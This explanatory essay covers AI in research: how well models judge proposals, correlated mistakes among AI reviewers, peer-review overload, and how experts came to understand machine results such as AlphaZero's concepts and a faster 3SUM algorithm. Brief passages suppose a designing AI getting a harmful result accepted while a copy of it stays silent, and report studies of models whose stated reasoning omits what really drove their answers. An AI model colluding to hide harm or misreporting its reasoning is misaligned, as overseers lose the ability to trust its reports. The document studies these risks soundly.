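In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The team estimated that another researcher would pick the higher-scored proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

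Even that score may be partly luck. A model guessing at random would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and the team tested many models, nearly all of which scored close to chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, it is also hard to rank the models.

The comparison may understate what both people and models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose two proposals addressed different questions.

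Models may be worse at judging research proposals than at solving set problems because it is harder to train them to do it. Developers can give a model millions of maths problems and have a computer mark the answers immediately. But it can take years to find out whether a research proposal was good, and nobody learns what the rejected ones would have led to. Human opinion is an unreliable substitute, since the researchers in TASTE agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals.

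Opinion matters less when a research decision has measurable results. *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI systems design experiments by comparing them with 24 human experts. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding system, and the best human attempt became the standard for comparison. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tested something closer to choosing a project by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published. The models chose similar topics but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, and the gap between the AI proposals and the human papers was largest on chance of success.

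An AI checker might therefore find a mistake in the quantum gravity equations but be little help in deciding whether physicists should spend ten years on them.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

People often ask several reviewers to check a result because one may catch what another misses. Suppose AI reviewers A and B each miss 10% of flaws. Out of 1,000 flaws, A misses 100. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B catches 90 of those 100, and both miss only 10, or 1% of the total. If B misses exactly the same flaws as A, both miss all 100, or 10% of the total, so the second review finds no additional flaws.

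Most cases fall in between. If each reviewer misses a share m of the flaws, and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between mistakes | Flaws that B catches, of the 100 that A missed | Share of all flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 72 | 2.8% |
| 0.39 | 55 | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 36 | 6.4% |
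| 1 | 0 | 10% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven families on judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39. By a standard formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

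The correlation might be different for flaws in scientific papers. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer among 100 people, so some of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

But other studies have found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using Claude to review a paper written with GPT-6 Astra, as Oppenheim did, is therefore probably better than using GPT-6 Astra to review it, but the two models may still miss the same errors.

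A model that checks its own work is a particularly weak safeguard. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they could catch the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. A different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of judge tended to make mistakes in the same places.

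People could give less weight to the votes of models that tend to err together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examined 18 models from six families and found that this beat a simple majority vote. But Kohli found that two established ways of weighting votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. No way of counting votes can reveal a flaw that every model misses.

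A check that works differently, such as a proof checker or a laboratory experiment, is a better addition than another language model because it is unlikely to share the mistakes that language models learn from similar text. This matters even more if the system that designed the molecule acts to get a harmful result accepted. A copy of that system might detect the harm and not report it, in which case neither would reveal the flaws that people most need to know about.

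### More results than reviewers can read

Even reliable checkers would not help if nobody had time to use them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that early-career researchers do much of this work, nearly always without pay.

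Journals are also short of reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), published on 1 December, quotes a letter from a journal that had rejected a paper unread because "our current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace". Turner had reviewed 13 papers for a single journal in six months and was declining more requests than ever. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that Sage and other publishers discussed the shortage in Frankfurt. AI-written papers contribute to the shortage. Anna Wexler, a journal editor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Marketplace (*AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself*, 2026) that it was disheartening to see colleagues submit them.

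Some institutions are limiting submissions. The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before review, has decided to cap the number each person can submit, as Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*. This reduces the load, but it also limits people with many good results. Others want to change how papers are reviewed. In December, *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) described one such plan.

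Journals could also let AI systems do more of the reviewing. But Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, warns that existing tools can be manipulated, and authors have a reason to try because they want their papers accepted.

Suppose a field produces 10,000 papers a year, 2,000 of them seriously flawed, and two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the flawed ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 20 flawed papers get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.39, about 90 do. In either case, human reviewers would still have to read around 8,000 sound papers and decide which deserved a specialist's time, and the models in TASTE were poor at that kind of judgement.

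## Turning machine results into human understanding

Even perfect checkers could only confirm that the cancer molecule works, not explain why. Experts have worked out the reasons behind several machine results, sometimes within weeks. Judging whether they succeeded requires a standard for what counts as understanding.

### How to tell whether someone understands

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that understanding was only a psychological by-product of science. Many scientists disagreed, though they had different ideas of what understanding was. Lord Kelvin tested his understanding of something by whether he could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to picture it.

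De Regt and Dieks treat models and pictures as tools for understanding. By their standard, a theory is intelligible to people who can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure inside, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

The same theory can be intelligible to one person and not to another. In *Science Needs Scientists*, Georgescu stresses that scientists need skill in using a theory, which they acquire by taking part in research. If she is right, no explanation of the quantum gravity equations, however good, would be enough on its own for someone to understand them.

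Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) chose this account in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* because it lets them judge understanding by what people can do. If an AI system discovered the best battery material ever made, chemists would understand the discovery only if they could apply its principle to other materials without a full computation. The team also proposed a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions both separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory. Krenn and Champion concede that this test cannot be used on a large scale.

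### Experiments designed by computer

Sometimes scientists already have the concept they need to explain a machine's result. Krenn and colleagues describe a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure. Researchers expected densely packed ammonia molecules, NH₃, but the search found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as the result of an ordinary acid–base reaction, in which one molecule passes a hydrogen nucleus to another. Chemists can now apply this idea to other materials under pressure without running a simulation.

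In 2017, Krenn's program found a method of entangling photons that uses crystals that each produce pairs of photons. If photons from different crystals follow exactly the same paths, it is impossible to tell which crystal they came from, and physicists can use this uncertainty to entangle them.

After reading de Regt's work, Krenn and his colleagues wrote a new program, Theseus, to produce designs that people could reuse. It represents an experiment as a drawing, with a dot for each photon's path and a line for each source that can produce a pair of photons. All the detectors fire together when the active sources connect every dot exactly once. If four dots form a square, either the two horizontal sources or the two vertical ones can do this. Suppose the horizontal sources produce photons of one polarisation and the vertical sources the other. If nothing reveals which pair of sources was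 active, the four photons are entangled, because all have the first polarisation or all have the second. A physicist can see this from the drawing without calculating anything.

Theseus also removes lines that a design does not need. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually grasp the resulting designs immediately, whereas earlier ones usually took weeks to understand. In one case, the team saw why a design for entangling two-level systems worked and extended it to systems with more levels.

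Six months of analysis did not reveal why the new gravitational-wave detector designs work. A simpler way of drawing them might help, as it did with the quantum experiments, but nobody has shown that one exists.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not know and teach them to grandmasters. The journal *PNAS* published the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, but the details and scores below come from the 2023 version.

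AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, favouring patterns that involved as few of the numbers as possible. They treated each pattern as a concept. They kept only concepts that were new, meaning they contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and that another AI system could learn from examples.

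They then gave puzzles based on these concepts to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The researchers did not say which score belonged to which player.

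| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each set | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

The four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the study had no comparison group that tried the second set without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The second set may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to distrust the most natural move.

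In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then moved the bishop to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could give up the queen several moves later and still come out ahead. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

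This is reasonable evidence that people can learn some of a superhuman system's ideas well enough to use them. It is weaker evidence that they could teach the ideas to others, because the researchers taught the grandmasters by example and did not ask them to teach anyone else.

### The quasi-Riemann proof

Mathematicians have an advantage over the grandmasters, because a proof contains the whole argument. On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the full Riemann proof, OpenAI released proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Under the full hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, whereas OpenAI's strongest version only rules out real parts above 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so this also rules out real parts below 1/8. Before this, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to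 0 and 1.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported on 19 October that experts had worked through the proof and found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

Four days later, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed one of OpenAI's manuscripts, which proves a slightly weaker bound of 11/12, was correct. He and others had identified the argument's ingredients in two weeks, but they were still trying to understand what made it work and how far the method could go.

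Other mathematicians started using the result at once, and they did not always need to understand it. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes that the 7/8 result is correct, and states that its author had not examined the proof. Under that assumption, the paper lowers the upper limit on the constant from 0.2, the best proven value, to 0.13963. The constant is zero if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

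Extending the method is better evidence of understanding. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the framework of the original argument and changes its parameters to get a bound below 7/8. But AI systems can now do some of this work too. According to *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026), Cureton and Thorner used the AI system AxiomProver to extend the result to a much larger family of functions. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) was written by someone who used AI to read OpenAI's proof, contributed an idea for improving it, and did not independently check the parts that idea relied on. De Regt's standard therefore works best if people have to show what they can do without AI.

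Bad writing can also make a proof hard to understand. In August 2026 Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a consistent way to label its points with complex numbers. Mathematicians had wondered about this since 1947. The paper, written with Claude, was nearly 100 pages long. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid found it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. The mathematician Philip Engel wrote a clearer version and did enough of the calculations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement, but Abouzaid said that the work of understanding the original proof had only just begun.

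### Simplifying the 3SUM algorithm

The best example of experts mastering an AI result involves 3SUM, the computer science problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades nobody could reduce the exponent.

In 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found a faster algorithm for a related problem, without further human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with two specialists in September. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a simpler, stronger version and shows that 3SUM on n numbers takes at most about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the time, even if each step takes no longer than before. The result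 matters because it shows that an improvement is possible and gives other researchers an idea to build on.

The idea concerns matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices combines a row of the first with a column of the second. Earlier work had shown how to solve 3SUM by finding a small selection of entries in a very large product. Calculating them one at a time is slow, and calculating the whole product wastes work on unneeded entries. Claude's algorithm adapts a 1982 method to do only the work needed for the selected entries.

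On 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, reduced the central trick to an identity that anyone who knows school algebra can check. Suppose one entry of the product is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any values of the x's and y's,

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σ [(xₐ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x_b − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (xₐ + x_b)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

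where the sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying out each bracket gives (xₐ + x_b)yⱼ + xₐqⱼ + pⱼqⱼ. When these are added up, the first terms cancel the product at the end, and the second terms cancel because the three q's add up to zero. Only p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ remains, since p₃ is zero.

The right-hand side uses seven multiplications and the left uses two, but many entries can share the six products inside the sum. The x's and y's can be anything, and Karingula and Lovett choose them to make this sharing possible. Each shared product is used in k entries, where k can be as large as they like, and only the seventh is specific to one entry. Suppose someone needs one entry in every 100, and k is 6,000. For every million entries in the table, the direct method takes 20,000 multiplications. The new one takes 11,000, of which 10,000 are for single entries and 1,000 are shared. Longer rows and columns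 can be split in half repeatedly, and the reduction grows with each split. Preparing the numbers to multiply takes extra work, but this is relatively small if the table is large enough.

Karingula and Lovett also had help from AI, including a large group of agents that looked for simplifications. But a reader can follow their identity without a machine and see why the saving occurs.

Within about two months of first seeing the algorithm, experts could explain it, extend it and say where it stopped working. Alman and Vassilevska Williams turned it into a data structure that can look up any entry on request, which refuted three further conjectures. They also identified a version of the matrix problem that their method does not speed up. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had a different 3SUM algorithm that avoids matrix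 multiplication, and had extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

### When an explanation misleads

A simple explanation may leave out the part that makes a result true. "Calculate only the entries you need" is an accurate summary of the 3SUM algorithm, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried this approach with other identities and failed. The algorithm works because its identity lets many entries share the same products. A student who knew only the summary would wrongly expect the approach to work with almost any fast matrix multiplication method.

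The explanation an AI system gives may also differ from how it reached its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These rates may not apply to newer models.

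Another Anthropic team looked inside a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

The school method is still a correct explanation of why the answer is 95. Similarly, biologists could test the mechanism an AI system gave for the cancer molecule, regardless of how the system actually chose the molecule. The mismatch matters more if doctors use the stated reasons to decide whether to trust the system. Those reasons might include late harm when the system had only maximised tumour shrinkage.

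People can also overestimate how well they understand something. In a 2002 study, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday objects such as zips and flush toilets. The ratings fell after people tried to explain step by step how the objects worked. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could encourage this illusion among scientists, who may mistake a system's ability to predict something for their own understanding of it. They added that scientists may believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. Messeri and Crockett drew mainly on earlier psychology and did not measure how often these errors occur in laboratories.

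The AlphaZero study may contain an example. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move in a puzzle, studied the rest of its plan and wrote, "Seems convincing to me." The plan was to gain space and activity for the pieces instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. In a new puzzle based on the same concept, the player considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black could then try to keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues concluded that this player had probably not learned the concept.

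RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) describes a conceptual discovery as one that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it. Only building on it is good evidence of understanding. Doctors who thought they understood the molecule could test themselves by predicting which of several new tumours would resist it and then checking in the laboratory. If they did no better than chance, they would know that either the explanation was wrong or they had not understood it.

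### Are some truths permanently beyond people?

Deutsch, who argued that an oracle could not replace explanations, also argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that can be explained. Any general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory. People can do the same with pencil and paper, and can use machines to add speed and memory. If understanding is also a kind of information processing, no AI system can understand something in a way that people could never reproduce. Deutsch compares belief in truths that people can never grasp to belief in the supernatural, because both assume that part of the world is closed to explanation.

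The philosopher Colin McGinn, by contrast, argues that human understanding probably has limits, because human brains are products of evolution just as rat brains are, and a rat will never learn algebra. He thinks the link between the brain and consciousness may lie beyond those limits. Deutsch would reply that people, unlike rats, can invent new concepts and languages, and that there is no reason to think this ability stops somewhere.

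Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out a calculation to understanding it. With enough time, someone could check all 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof by hand and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Understanding seems to require keeping the main ideas in mind together, and a notebook does not obviously help with that. People get around this limit by inventing concepts that combine many steps into one, as Theseus's drawings do, but nobody has shown that every explanation can be condensed enough for a person to keep in mind.

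Logic sets some limits. Any fixed set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic has short theorems whose shortest proofs are too long for any book or computer to hold. Since AI systems could not write out those proofs either, the more relevant theorems are those whose shortest proofs a machine can handle but people cannot. Mathematicians can sometimes shorten such proofs by adopting stronger axioms, but no choice of axioms removes the problem entirely.

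The machine results experts have studied so far give Deutsch some support. AlphaZero was trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that its network contains many concepts human players use. Machines and people working on the same problem may therefore often arrive at similar ideas. The quasi-Riemann proof and the 3SUM algorithm also turned out to combine ideas specialists already knew.

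But we can't conclude from these cases that people will understand every machine result. Schut and colleagues threw out concepts that another AI system could not learn, which may have removed the hardest ones. The mathematicians had complete arguments to study, whereas the molecule would come without an argument. Experts should also find results built from familiar ideas easiest to follow.

For a patient, it may not matter who is right. If biologists needed 30 years to work out how the molecule cures cancer, Deutsch could fairly say that the mechanism had never been beyond human understanding. But long before then, doctors would have had to decide whether to use the molecule.
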